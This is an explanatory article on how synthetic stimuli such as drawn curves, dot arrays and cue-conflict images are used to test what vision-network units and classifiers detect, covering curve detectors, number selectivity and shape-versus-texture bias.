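The last column is the summed-arrow index without angle doubling, assuming the unit activates equally throughout the range and not at all outside it. Real activations fade gradually, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the model shows that a curve detector's tuning width depends on the radius of the arc. Two researchers could test the same unit with arcs of different radii and correctly report different selectivity for orientation. A tuning curve measured at one radius would not reveal this interaction between orientation and curvature.

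### Corners that point the right way

A unit that responds to so many radii, and even to straight edges, might be detecting any shape with the right orientation rather than curves specifically. If so, a chevron pointing upwards would activate it as strongly as an arch. The team couldn't draw every possible shape, so it chose angles as a test case. Each drawing had two straight arms meeting at a corner, and the drawings differed in how sharp the corner was and which way it pointed.

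The heat map of the unit's responses to corners showed two thin lines, brightest where they touched. Each line came from drawings with one arm along a tangent of the unit's preferred curve, meaning the direction of that curve at a point. The right orientation was therefore not enough to activate the unit, because otherwise it would have responded to corners pointing in its preferred direction however sharp they were.

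The model for arcs predicts this pattern. A corner that turns through an angle *φ* contains only two directions, *θ* − *φ*/2 and *θ* + *φ*/2. The unit should therefore fire near *θ* = *θ*₀ + *φ*/2 and *θ* = *θ*₀ − *φ*/2, with a gap between them that widens as the corner sharpens. Sharp corners in the middle of the gap point exactly the right way, but neither arm runs in the right direction. The unit's weak response to these corners counts against the rival hypothesis. The lines *θ* = *θ*₀ ± *φ*/2 meet where the corner is so shallow that the drawing resembles a gentle curve.

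The team then drew a series of shapes between angles and curves. With each rounder shape, the strongest activation rose and the space between the two lines filled in, until they formed the solid triangle that curves produce. A corner detector would have responded less as the shapes became rounder.

This is good evidence that roundness matters. It also shows that one straight arm in the right place produces some activation. The label "curve detector" is therefore most reliable when the activation is strong, since a weak activation could come from a line, a corner or a poor curve.

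### Wisps, echoes and gaps

Thin wisps ran through the triangles, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team concluded that curve detectors are fragile, and saw the same problem in simple edge detectors as early as the network's second layer. Because the team had varied only orientation and curvature, it expected worse instabilities among all the other ways pixels can change.

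These swings may have little to do with curves, even though they are not noise. An experimenter who draws one outlined arc and one filled arc could find a difference of three standard deviations and attribute it to the fill, when rotating either drawing by one degree would have produced the same difference. Drawing each condition at many slightly different positions and angles, then comparing the averages, would guard against this mistake.

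The team compared whole families of units using radial tuning curves, which are tuning curves wrapped around a circle. The angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the activation, so each unit appears as a petal pointing towards its preferred orientation. InceptionV1 has curve units in four consecutive layers, and 3b is the third. In the first two, the plots also show a second, smaller petal 180° away, which the team called an echo.

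If a unit responded only to direction, as the simple model assumes, it would fire for both an arch and its upside-down copy, because the two run in the same direction at their midpoints. The units in 3b don't show these echoes, so they must also respond to which way the curve bends. The simple model explains the triangle but doesn't account for this sensitivity to bend.

The petals in 3b leave two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because 3b also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves in two very different orientations and help fill the gaps.

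### The four claims

Calling a unit a curve detector can mean several things, and the OpenAI team distinguished four. The table gives the main evidence for each. Attribution, which appears twice, multiplies the previous layer's activations by the weights connecting them to the unit. This shows which parts of a photograph raised the unit's activation.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
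| Causality | The units respond to curves themselves, and not to something that accompanies curves | Feature visualization and attribution |
| Generality | They respond to many kinds of curve, across radii, colours, brightness and textures | Synthetic stimuli |
| Purity | They have no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs, attribution and the network's weights |
| Family | Together they cover all orientations | Activations on rotated photographs |

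Drawn curves seem to give stronger causal evidence than feature visualization. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even with a reward for varied images. But the optimised images also contain bright, contrasting colours and short lines perpendicular to the curve, and the images alone don't show how much each of these contributes to the activation. A black arc on a blank background has neither. The series of drawings from angles to curves is better still, because it changes only roundness. Neither method shows that curves are what activates the unit in photographs, so attribution is needed to test that.

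The drawn curves support the claim that curve detectors generalise across radius, fill and colour. The variants described do not include textured curves, so the claim about texture relies more on photographs. The wisps also weaken the case for generality. The overall pattern of activation is invariant to colour, but a trivial change to an individual drawing could still shift its activation by several standard deviations.

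Testing purity requires natural images, because researchers can only draw stimuli they have thought of. Drawings can make a unit in the next layer, 4a:406, look like an upward curve detector with odd extra responses, but photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans. Drawings can still provide evidence against purity. They revealed the echoes, and they can show a double curve detector's second preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues accept that even all their evidence together does not rule out a second trigger, and conclude only that any such trigger must be rare or weak.

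The drawings raise the most doubt about the claim that the family of curve detectors covers "all orientations". If this means that every orientation has its own unit, the gaps in the radial plot show that it is false. The claim holds in a looser sense, because neighbouring units and double curve detectors respond somewhat to the curves in between.

### A curve detector built by hand

Anyone who understands how a unit works should be able to build one. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe a network whose weights they set themselves, without training. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, they reimplemented hundreds of neurons across five layers, using a small Python program to fill in the roughly 50,000 weights.

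The design combines edge filters into crude lines, crude lines into better lines and small early curves, and these into full curve detectors. At each stage, the weights are positive where the simpler shape lies along the tangent of the larger one. The units in a family are rotated copies of each other, so one design works for every orientation and there is much less to analyze. The design also explains the result with corners, since a single arm along the tangent supplies some of the pieces that the unit adds up.

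To check the hand-built curve detectors, the researchers showed the same drawn curves to both networks. The hand-built units had approximately the same activations as the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Drawings were a much more useful test than photographs would have been, because they let the researchers compare two unrelated networks at every orientation and radius, including those that are rare in ImageNet.

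The person who set the hand-built network's weights did not look at the trained network's weights, so the match is strong evidence that the method can detect curves. It is weaker evidence that the two networks compute the same thing, because the comparison varied only radius and orientation. The hand-built network could not handle colours and textures as the trained one does, and testing both on coloured and textured arcs would have shown this difference.

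### The missing curve detectors

The network might have gaps in 3b because it represents curves in those directions poorly, or because it represents them with mixtures of units. Testing one unit at a time can't distinguish these explanations, because it doesn't show how a mixture responds.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained an SAE on the branch of 3b where curve detectors are concentrated, then measured how its features responded to the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units. Others peaked in the gaps, at orientations where no single unit did. This favours the second explanation, that the information was already in the layer but the radial plot did not show it because each petal represented a single unit.

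Gorton also looked at 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors. The three SAE features most strongly connected to it were a curve in one direction, a curve in the other, and a double curve. To test whether the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE, Gorton trained two more SAEs with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature's maximum activation shrank and those of the two single curves grew. This is consistent with 3b:359 carrying two separate features, though the evidence is weaker because the result depends on a training setting.

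These extra detectors are harder to count than to find, because a larger SAE might find more "curve detectors" in the same network. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle, which is a fair model of orientation. SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 features spread them around the circle, and each feature covered a shorter arc as the number grew, because this slightly improved the training score. When the points varied in strength as well as angle, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra features after about two per dimension, or four for a circle.

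The researchers could not settle which case applies to real networks. In 3b, a meaningful fraction of the features in a 7,680-feature SAE were almost identical to another feature, but these may be duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the language model Llama 3.1, where each SAE feature responds to a restricted region of a continuous property, much as a neuron with a tuning curve does. So Gorton's features are good evidence that 3b represents curves at the missing angles, but they are a poor guide to how many curve detectors it has.

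### Other networks and a continuous curve

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also finds curve detectors in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them very differently from InceptionV1. The researchers found second-layer SAE features that looked like curve detectors by eye, then plotted their radial tuning curves. Each feature fired at a specific angle, and together they covered all angles.

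Rotation can also separate curves from lines without any drawings. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton trained a relative of the SAE on 3b's activations for 16 rotations of each photograph and their mirror images. Curve features matched themselves only after a full 360° turn, while a line feature matched itself after 180°. This difference determines whether an orientation index should double its angles, and here it came from the network's activations rather than the experimenter's choice of formula.

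Six years after the original study, Cammarata and others returned to the same units. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that both the neurons and the SAE features are fragments of one continuous object. They replaced the SAE's single directions with blocks, which are groups of directions that activate together. Within a block, the size of the response indicates how strongly a property is present, and its position indicates which version. When they rotated drawn curves through 360°, one 16-dimensional block stayed active throughout, and its activations traced a closed loop.

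They then split the loop into harmonics, patterns that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and its upside-down copy, which may explain why the responses of some curve units in InceptionV1 repeat every 180° instead of the expected 360°. Fel and colleagues say that those units respond to the second harmonic. A unit that responded to a mixture of the first and second would have a large petal and a smaller opposite one. This could also explain the echoes in the earlier layers, although Fel and colleagues do not test it.

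A blog post about the work by Fel, Kowal and Byun, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, describes the harmonics as symmetries that the model has learned. That reading may be too strong. A tuning curve shaped like a cosine contains only the first harmonic, but any narrower peak must also contain higher ones. Ordinary curve detectors that each fire over a narrow range of angles would therefore produce a second and a third harmonic even if the network had learned nothing about 180° or 120° symmetry. Fel and colleagues report that the block's harmonics are far from random, but those of a family of narrow peaks would be too. The units whose tuning repeats every 180° are better evidence for the second harmonic, because they show the symmetry directly. The equivalent evidence for the third would be a unit with three equal petals, 120° apart.

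## Can a stimulus set separate number from area, size and density?

The number of dots in an image is harder to isolate than the radius of a drawn arc, which an experimenter can change without changing the arc's orientation. If 16 dots replace 4 dots of 100 pixels each and the dots stay the same size, they cover 1,600 pixels instead of 400. To keep the total at 400, each dot has to shrink to 25 pixels. Spacing has the same problem, because extra dots either sit closer together inside the old outline or spread out into a larger one. Total area is the number of dots multiplied by dot size, so no set of images can vary the number while holding both total area and dot size constant.

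Researchers therefore use several sets of images, each holding different properties constant, and look for units that respond to number in the same way in all of them.

### Three sets of dots

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for such units in a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a task that doesn't involve counting. They recorded 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, counting each of its 768 channels at each of 49 positions as a separate unit. Their images covered 16 numbers of dots, which were 1 and every even number from 2 to 30. They drew seven images for each number in each of three sets, or 336 in all.

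| Set | Held constant | Still changes with number |
|---|---|---|
| Random dots | Average dot size | Total area rises |
| Equal area | Total area and average distance between dots | Dot size falls |
| Equal outline, with varied shapes | Outline around the items | Items crowd together |

Total area grows from about 150 to 4,600 pixels in the random-dot set as the number of dots increases from 1 to 30, but stays at 1,200 pixels in the equal-area set. A unit that responds to total area should therefore have a sloping tuning curve for random dots and a flat one for equal-area dots.

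Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), with number and stimulus set as factors, to identify number-selective units. An ANOVA compares the differences between cell averages with the spread of activations inside each cell. In a network without noise, that spread comes from the random placement of the dots. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the factor had no effect. A unit counted as number-selective if *p* was below 0.01 for number but not for stimulus set or for the interaction. In total, 3,601 units (9.6 per cent) met this criterion.

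Each of these units had a preferred number, and their tuning curves were wider for larger numbers, as in monkey neurons. Nasr and colleagues then trained a small classifier on only these units' responses to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The three sets don't fully separate number from other properties. The total length of the dots' edges grows with number, about 30-fold in the random-dot set and 5.5-fold in the equal-area set. A unit that responds to edges would therefore have rising curves in both sets, and only their steepness would show that it was responding to edges. The outline is constant only for images with more than four items, but about two-thirds of the selected units preferred 1, 2 or 4.

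### More images, fewer number units

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the test with more images. About 2 per cent of units passed with 20 images per cell, and none passed with 80. They also showed the original number of images to an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8 per cent of its units passed. They concluded that Nasr and colleagues had been misled by testing tens of thousands of units on a few hundred images.

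Testing so many units produces false positives, but too few to explain the result. A unit whose response depends on neither number nor stimulus set has about a 1 per cent chance of passing. That would give about 370 units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. The chance would still be about 1 per cent with 80 images per cell, because the threshold for *p* doesn't depend on the number of images.

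The likelier cause is the requirement that stimulus set and interaction have no significant effect. This treats a high *p*-value as evidence of invariance, when it may only mean that the experimenter drew too few images to detect a difference. Imagine a unit whose activation rises in equal steps from 2 for one dot to 18 for thirty. Its average activation is 9.88 in one set, 10.00 in another and 10.12 in the third, and activations within a cell have a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the ANOVA misses the difference between the sets is approximately:

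| Images per cell | Total images | Probability of missing the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 84% |
| 20 | 960 | 41% |
| 80 | 3,840 | Under 1% |

The same unit would usually count as number-selective with 7 images per cell but almost never with 80. The interaction test is even less sensitive because it covers many possible differences between the tuning curves at once.

### What the fall to zero shows

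A perfectly invariant number unit would pass both invariance tests about 98 per cent of the time, no matter how many images the experimenter used. Zhang and Wu's result is therefore good evidence that no unit in the network is perfectly invariant to the change of stimulus set.

Units that fail the test may still carry information about number. In the example above, number accounts for about 96 per cent of the variance in activation and stimulus set for about 0.04 per cent, yet the unit fails with 80 images per cell. Zhang and Wu counted the units that passed, but we can't tell from that count how large the effect of stimulus set was in the units that failed. It may have been negligible in some and nearly as large as the effect of number in others. The classifier's 81 per cent accuracy is better evidence that the units together carry information about number.

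Zhang and Wu also trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots in images from the three sets. In that network, 68.4 per cent of units passed, and about 60 per cent still did with 100 images per cell. So a network can learn units that are invariant enough to pass with a large sample, but training on photographs did not produce them.

Even those units may be invariant only to the differences between the three sets. When Zhang and Wu made dot size vary 50 per cent more than in training, the network's accuracy fell from 95.6 to 64.2 per cent.

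Nasr and Nieder (2021) later used 40 images per cell in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* and still found that 10.47 per cent of units passed. Three features of the study made its invariance tests easier to pass, which may explain the apparent conflict with Zhang and Wu. The study used only five numbers, from 0 to 4, for a total of 600 images. Nasr and Nieder also added random noise to the network's units, since otherwise every blank image would have produced the same activation. Noise widens the spread within each cell and so hides small effects of stimulus set. The images with zero dots were blank in all three sets, so the sets couldn't differ there.

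### Measuring the effect of the stimulus set

A better analysis would report how much the stimulus set matters, for example by giving the shares of each unit's variance that come from number, stimulus set and their interaction. Small samples bias these shares slightly upward. Once the experimenter corrects for that, adding images makes the estimates more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

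An equivalence test goes further and requires positive evidence of invariance. The experimenter decides in advance the largest difference to ignore, such as a tenth of the unit's tuning range, which is 1.6 for the unit in the example. The unit passes if the confidence interval for the difference between two sets lies entirely between −1.6 and 1.6. It has to pass at every number and for every pair of sets, because two tuning curves can have the same average but different shapes.

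Suppose two sets differ by 0.24 at 12 dots. With seven images per cell, the 90 per cent interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so the unit passes. If the standard deviation within cells were 3 instead of 1, the interval would run from −2.4 to 2.9, and the unit would fail for lack of evidence. With 80 images per cell and a standard deviation of 3, the interval would narrow to between −0.5 and 1.0, and the unit would pass. More images help a nearly invariant unit pass, whereas under the original criterion they make it more likely to fail.

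Researchers could reasonably choose different margins, based on how much invariance they think a number unit needs. Under the original criterion, by contrast, the percentage of number units depends heavily on how many images the researchers generate.

### Number units without training

Zhang and Wu meant their random network as a control, because if units in an untrained network pass a test, passing doesn't show that training produced them. Nasr and Nieder ran the same comparison. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) also ran it in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, using AlexNet and keeping the original ANOVA criterion. All three groups found more number-selective units before training than after.

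| Study | Untrained network | Network trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| Nasr and Nieder | 16.9% | 10.5% |
| Cho and colleagues | 7.7% | 5.7% |

Zhang and Wu consider the untrained result absurd, so they take it as proof that the test is flawed. Gwangsu Kim and colleagues, who reported number-selective units in an untrained AlexNet in 2021, treat it as a discovery. According to a summary from KAIST, the South Korean university, their findings suggest that innate cognitive functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of a layered network without learning.

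Even a random network has layers of local filters and thresholds, and extra dots give those filters more edges to respond to. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes how tuning to an intermediate number could arise from a weighted sum of units that increase and units that decrease with number. For example, if one unit's response rises until 8 dots and then levels off, and another's stays level until 8 and then falls, their sum peaks at 8. Trained networks may not work this way, since Nasr and colleagues found few steadily rising or falling units in theirs, and silencing those units left the proportion of tuned units about the same.

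"Untrained" can also mean different things. An abstract from the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) describes an "untrained" AlexNet made by shuffling the weights of a trained one. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the overall distribution of weight values, which came from training. Drawing the weights at random, as Zhang and Wu did, is a cleaner test of what architecture alone can do.

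The evidence favours a modest version of Kim's view. Cho and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 256 number-selective units to identify which of two images had more dots. It was right 84.5 per cent of the time with units from the untrained AlexNet and 85.4 per cent with units from the trained one. Architecture alone therefore seems to be enough for a rough comparison of dot numbers. It is much less clear whether individual untrained units detect number, because the evidence for this relies on the criterion that testing with more images undermines.

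Training made more difference when the cues conflicted. Cho and colleagues mixed white and black dots and trained a classifier to choose the image with the higher *proportion* of white. In the conflicting cases, that image had fewer white dots in total. On these, the untrained network scored 49.9 per cent, no better than guessing, while the network trained on photographs scored 60.6 per cent and one trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5 per cent. The noise-trained network looks like the best of the three on conflicting cues alone, but it scored only 52.3 per cent when the cues agreed, compared with 78.9 per cent for the network trained on photographs.

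Cho and colleagues also compared the directions along which activations varied with number and with proportion. Training on photographs widened the angle between the two directions in all 12 architectures they tested. The count of number-selective units went down, so it would not have shown this change.

It is also unclear whether networks use their number units for anything. Nasr and Nieder trained a classifier on the number-selective units and then silenced those that preferred zero. The classifier got worse at recognising blank images, but silencing as many other units did not have this effect. This shows that the classifier relied on the zero-preferring units, but the object-recognition network may never use them. *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* describes a network that was trained on number after object recognition. Its initial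 number units were not critical to the number representations it formed later.

### Number, size and spacing in one regression

Researchers can estimate how much each property contributes, rather than look for units that respond only to number. *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues, 2020) describes each image by three properties that can vary independently: number, Size (total area multiplied by the area of one dot) and Spacing (the area of the region containing the dots, multiplied by the area available per dot). The dataset has 13 levels of each property and 10 images for every combination, or 21,970 images in all.

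Forty students and 144 neural networks then chose which of two images had more dots. The networks had learned from dot images without labels, and a linear classifier read out their choices. Leaving out a small correction for random guesses, the model of each participant's choices was:

P(choose right) = Φ(*β*₀ + *β*ₙ log₂ *r*ₙ + *β*ₛ log₂ *r*ₛ + *β*ₚ log₂ *r*ₚ)

Here *r*ₙ, *r*ₛ and *r*ₚ are the ratios of number, Size and Spacing between the right and left images, and Φ is the S-shaped curve that turns any total into a probability. The constant *β*₀ allows for a preference for one side.

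A positive *β*ₙ doesn't prove that a participant used number. If the number of dots doubles while Size stays the same, total area still grows by a factor of √2 and each dot's area shrinks by the same factor. In general:

log(total area) = ½ log(number) + ½ log(Size)

log(total perimeter) = ¾ log(number) + ¼ log(Size)

Someone who chose purely by total area would therefore have equal coefficients for number and Size, despite ignoring number. Choosing purely by total perimeter would make the number coefficient three times the Size coefficient. Testolin and colleagues treated the three coefficients as a vector and measured its angle from the number axis. The angle is 0° for choosing by number alone, 45° for total area and about 18° for total perimeter.

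The students' arrow was 10.8° from the number axis and 18.4° from the perimeter axis, so number described their behavior better than perimeter did. Size or Spacing still detectably influenced 35 of the 40 students. After one pass through their training images, the networks were closer to perimeter (11.7°) than to number (15.6°). After 200 passes, they were 4.5° from number, closer than the students were.

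The same regression could describe a single unit, with the unit's activation in place of the choice. It would need extra terms for units that prefer a middling number, since a straight line can't represent a peak. Unlike the ANOVA criterion, it would separate units that are slightly sensitive to area from units that mostly respond to it. Testolin and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had yet systematically examined how magnitudes other than number affect single units.

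### From dots to objects

Replacing dots with pictures of objects doesn't remove the link between number, size and area. In *NumerosityVLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to count apples, butterflies and human figures. The three weakest models improved from 20 to 32 per cent when Fu and colleagues fixed the total area instead of the size of each object. This may be because the objects were larger and easier to detect, rather than because the total area was constant. The total was fixed at the area that 100 objects covered in the original images, so the objects were larger in every image with fewer than 100.

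Fixing the outline made no significant difference. Fu and colleagues also reported a far larger effect size for the choice of model than for any of the visual conditions. Model choice had a partial *ω*² of 0.325, an estimate of the share of variance it explains after excluding the variance due to the other factors.

In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023), Wu, Ge and colleagues measured the activations of AlexNet's 1,000 output units, one for each ImageNet category, on photographs with one to seven labelled objects. Average activation rose with the number of objects. Photographs with seven objects probably also have more clutter and smaller objects, so this result alone can't show that number is the cause. Wu and colleagues therefore also cut objects out of photographs and placed them on a black background, with total area approximately matched. Activation again rose with number,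 even when they filled the cut-out shapes with white noise. The effect may therefore depend on the number of separate patches, whether or not they contain recognisable objects.

Computer-generated scenes offer more control than photographs and more realism than dots. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger used photorealistic ones in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* and found that networks trained to recognise objects encode number even when the objects and the setting change. A network that had only learned how much edge or area one kind of object adds would struggle when the objects changed, because other kinds add different amounts.

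## What if the stimuli change more than one property?

An object's shape and texture are as hard to separate as number and area, and researchers have argued since 2018 about which of them image classifiers use. Their experiments measure what a whole network relies on to name an object, rather than what one unit detects, but a confound in the stimuli can explain a network's answer as well as a unit's activation.

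### Cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 of these images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the family that includes InceptionV1 and AlexNet.) They combined the photographs using style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's activations match the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another.

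They had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which the networks recognised much less well than people did. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so they might have done poorly because these images looked unfamiliar, regardless of which cues were missing. Images made with style transfer looked more like photographs.

An answer counted as correct if it named either the shape or the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9 per cent of their correct decisions, while VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, chose it in 17.2 per cent. InceptionV1 chose shape in 31.2 per cent, so a network can contain curve detectors and still usually answer by texture. ResNet-50, which most of the later studies use, chose shape in 22.1 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs redone in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category.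 This network chose shape in 81 per cent of its correct decisions, and they concluded that the bias came from the training data rather than the network's design.

### How much of the image each cue fills

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the object's shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that texture influenced the classifications more than shape did because there was more of it. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and changed only the images.

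| Cue-conflict images | Shape decisions | Answers naming either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |

Halving an object's height and width cuts its textured area to a quarter but its outline only to half, so the ratio of outline to textured area doubles.

The white background changes two properties. It removes texture and makes the object's outline stand out more, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 21 to 66 per cent comes from each. Wolff and Wolff got cleaner evidence by training small networks on ten simple colours, shapes and textures. The networks preferred whichever features filled the most pixels, and the preference reversed when the largest and smallest features swapped sizes.

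Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background texture in steps. They checked whether a network's activations for an image were closer to those for another image with the same shape or one with the same texture, rather than asking the network for a category. As the background faded, the same-shape image was the closer match more often for every network. This was also true of a ResNet-50 with random weights, which suggested that same-shape images might match just because their pixels overlapped. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions. For all the networks, the same-shape image was still the closer match more often than the same-texture one.

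### Three objections

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the 2018 experiment:

- The texture cue also carried colour and local contours. A boat with "chair texture" contains recognisable pieces of chair, so a network that answers "chair" may be using shape.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object.
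- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The results with white backgrounds support the objection about coverage. The icons could have affected only people, and it's unclear how much they did. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and answer by texture, and the participants still favoured shape. But if they saw the same icons, the icons may have influenced those answers too. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead of icons, but their images contained no conflicting cues, so their experiment doesn't show how much the icons affected people either.

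People may also have chosen shape because they couldn't make out the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 participants to identify one cue at a time in the 2018 images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed cue suppression as an alternative. The experimenter takes an ordinary photograph, weakens one cue, and measures how much of its accuracy the network keeps. To suppress shape, they cut each of 800 photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid for global shape and a 6×6 grid for local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, smoothing surfaces but leaving strong edges. To suppress colour,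 they converted the photographs to greyscale.

| Accuracy kept after suppressing | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent without global shape, but only 28 per cent without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance.

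The finer grid removes more than local shape. Shuffling 36 pieces also destroys the object's overall arrangement, so the 28 per cent is the accuracy without global shape and without any intact part wider than about 37 pixels. The shuffling would also disrupt coarse textures, such as broad stripes.

### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check measures whether a transformation changed the intended property and left the others unchanged. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by the variation in brightness within small windows and by the share of the image's energy in fine detail. They also used two measures of shape, both of which compared the edges at each position before and after the transformation. They averaged the two texture measures into one score and the two shape measures into another, with 1 meaning no loss.

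| Transformation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling, 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The two blurs average neighbouring pixels whether or not they are similar, so they remove more texture but also damage more edges. Burgert and colleagues chose the bilateral filter as the best compromise.

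The same table also shows a problem with their main comparison. The filter left about half of the texture score, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape score. A network that relied equally on both cues could easily lose more accuracy from shuffling, because shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. The 80 per cent that ResNet-50 kept "without texture" was measured with much of the texture still present.

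The scores can also miss a change or exaggerate one. Burgert and colleagues capped the texture measures at 1, so the score stays at 1.00 even if shuffling adds fine detail. The shape measures depend on exact position. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, and its shape score fell sharply even though the object was as recognisable as before.

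### New edges and unfamiliar images

Shuffling adds detail because it creates straight edges wherever two unrelated pieces meet. To test whether these edges explain the loss of accuracy, Burgert and colleagues copied the two-pixel-wide seams from each shuffled photograph onto the intact original.

| Network and grid | Seams only | Shuffled pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, 4×4 | 81% | 55% |
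| Standard ResNet-50, 8×8 | 54% | 7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN), 8×8 | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling caused a much larger drop than the seams alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that the seams don't explain the whole effect. But with the 8×8 grid, the seams alone produced about half of the standard ResNet-50's drop. Some of that may come from the seams interrupting real contours. The seams barely affected ConvNeXtV2, so comparing the two networks on shuffled photographs partly measures how sensitive each is to seams.

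Accuracy may also fall because the network wasn't trained on anything like a shuffled photograph, a general problem with synthetic inputs. This makes the benefit of modern training hard to interpret. Modern training often blanks out rectangles or pastes part of one photograph onto another, so the modern ResNet-50 may have kept 62 per cent because it was trained on cut-up images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

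### Preference and reliance

Even with perfect stimuli, experiments that put texture and shape in conflict could give different answers from experiments that remove one of them. Suppose a network scores each category by adding 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and classifies an image correctly if the right category gets more than 1 point and beats the others. For a cat with an elephant's skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the network always follows texture when the two conflict. Yet it still recognises an ordinary cat when either cue is removed, because the remaining cue supplies at least 2 points. The conflict experiment would therefore show that the network favours texture, even though it doesn't depend on either cue.

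VGG-16's 17.2 per cent and ResNet-50's 80 per cent are therefore compatible. Both groups claimed more than they had measured. Geirhos and colleagues measured a preference for texture but concluded that machine recognition relies on texture too much. Burgert and colleagues measured reliance, but they denied in their title a bias that others had defined as a preference.

The imaginary network is like the unit that either a curve or a clock can activate, so removing one cue at a time can't show which cues it uses. Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also removing cues in pairs, leaving only one. Accuracy was highest with only shape, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour. This suggests that shape matters most, though the test relies on the same imperfect transformations.

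Using both methods on the same network gives stronger evidence. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a classifier partly to imitate a network that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so pick up edges well. This classifier categorized cue-conflict images by shape more often than an ordinary one did, and it lost more accuracy as the shuffled image pieces got smaller. Kihara and colleagues describe the cue-conflict result only as a shift in preference, because it doesn't prove that the classifier relies less on texture.

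### Replies from 2026

Jiang and colleagues tried to compare shape and texture suppression at equal levels of damage. They described each photograph with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and calculated *J*, the spread between the 16 categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a transformation is then:

damage = 1 − *J*(transformed) / *J*(original)

If *J* falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Researchers blurred photographs to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, at many strengths, then compared accuracy where the damage was similar. All five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests they rely more on texture than on shape.

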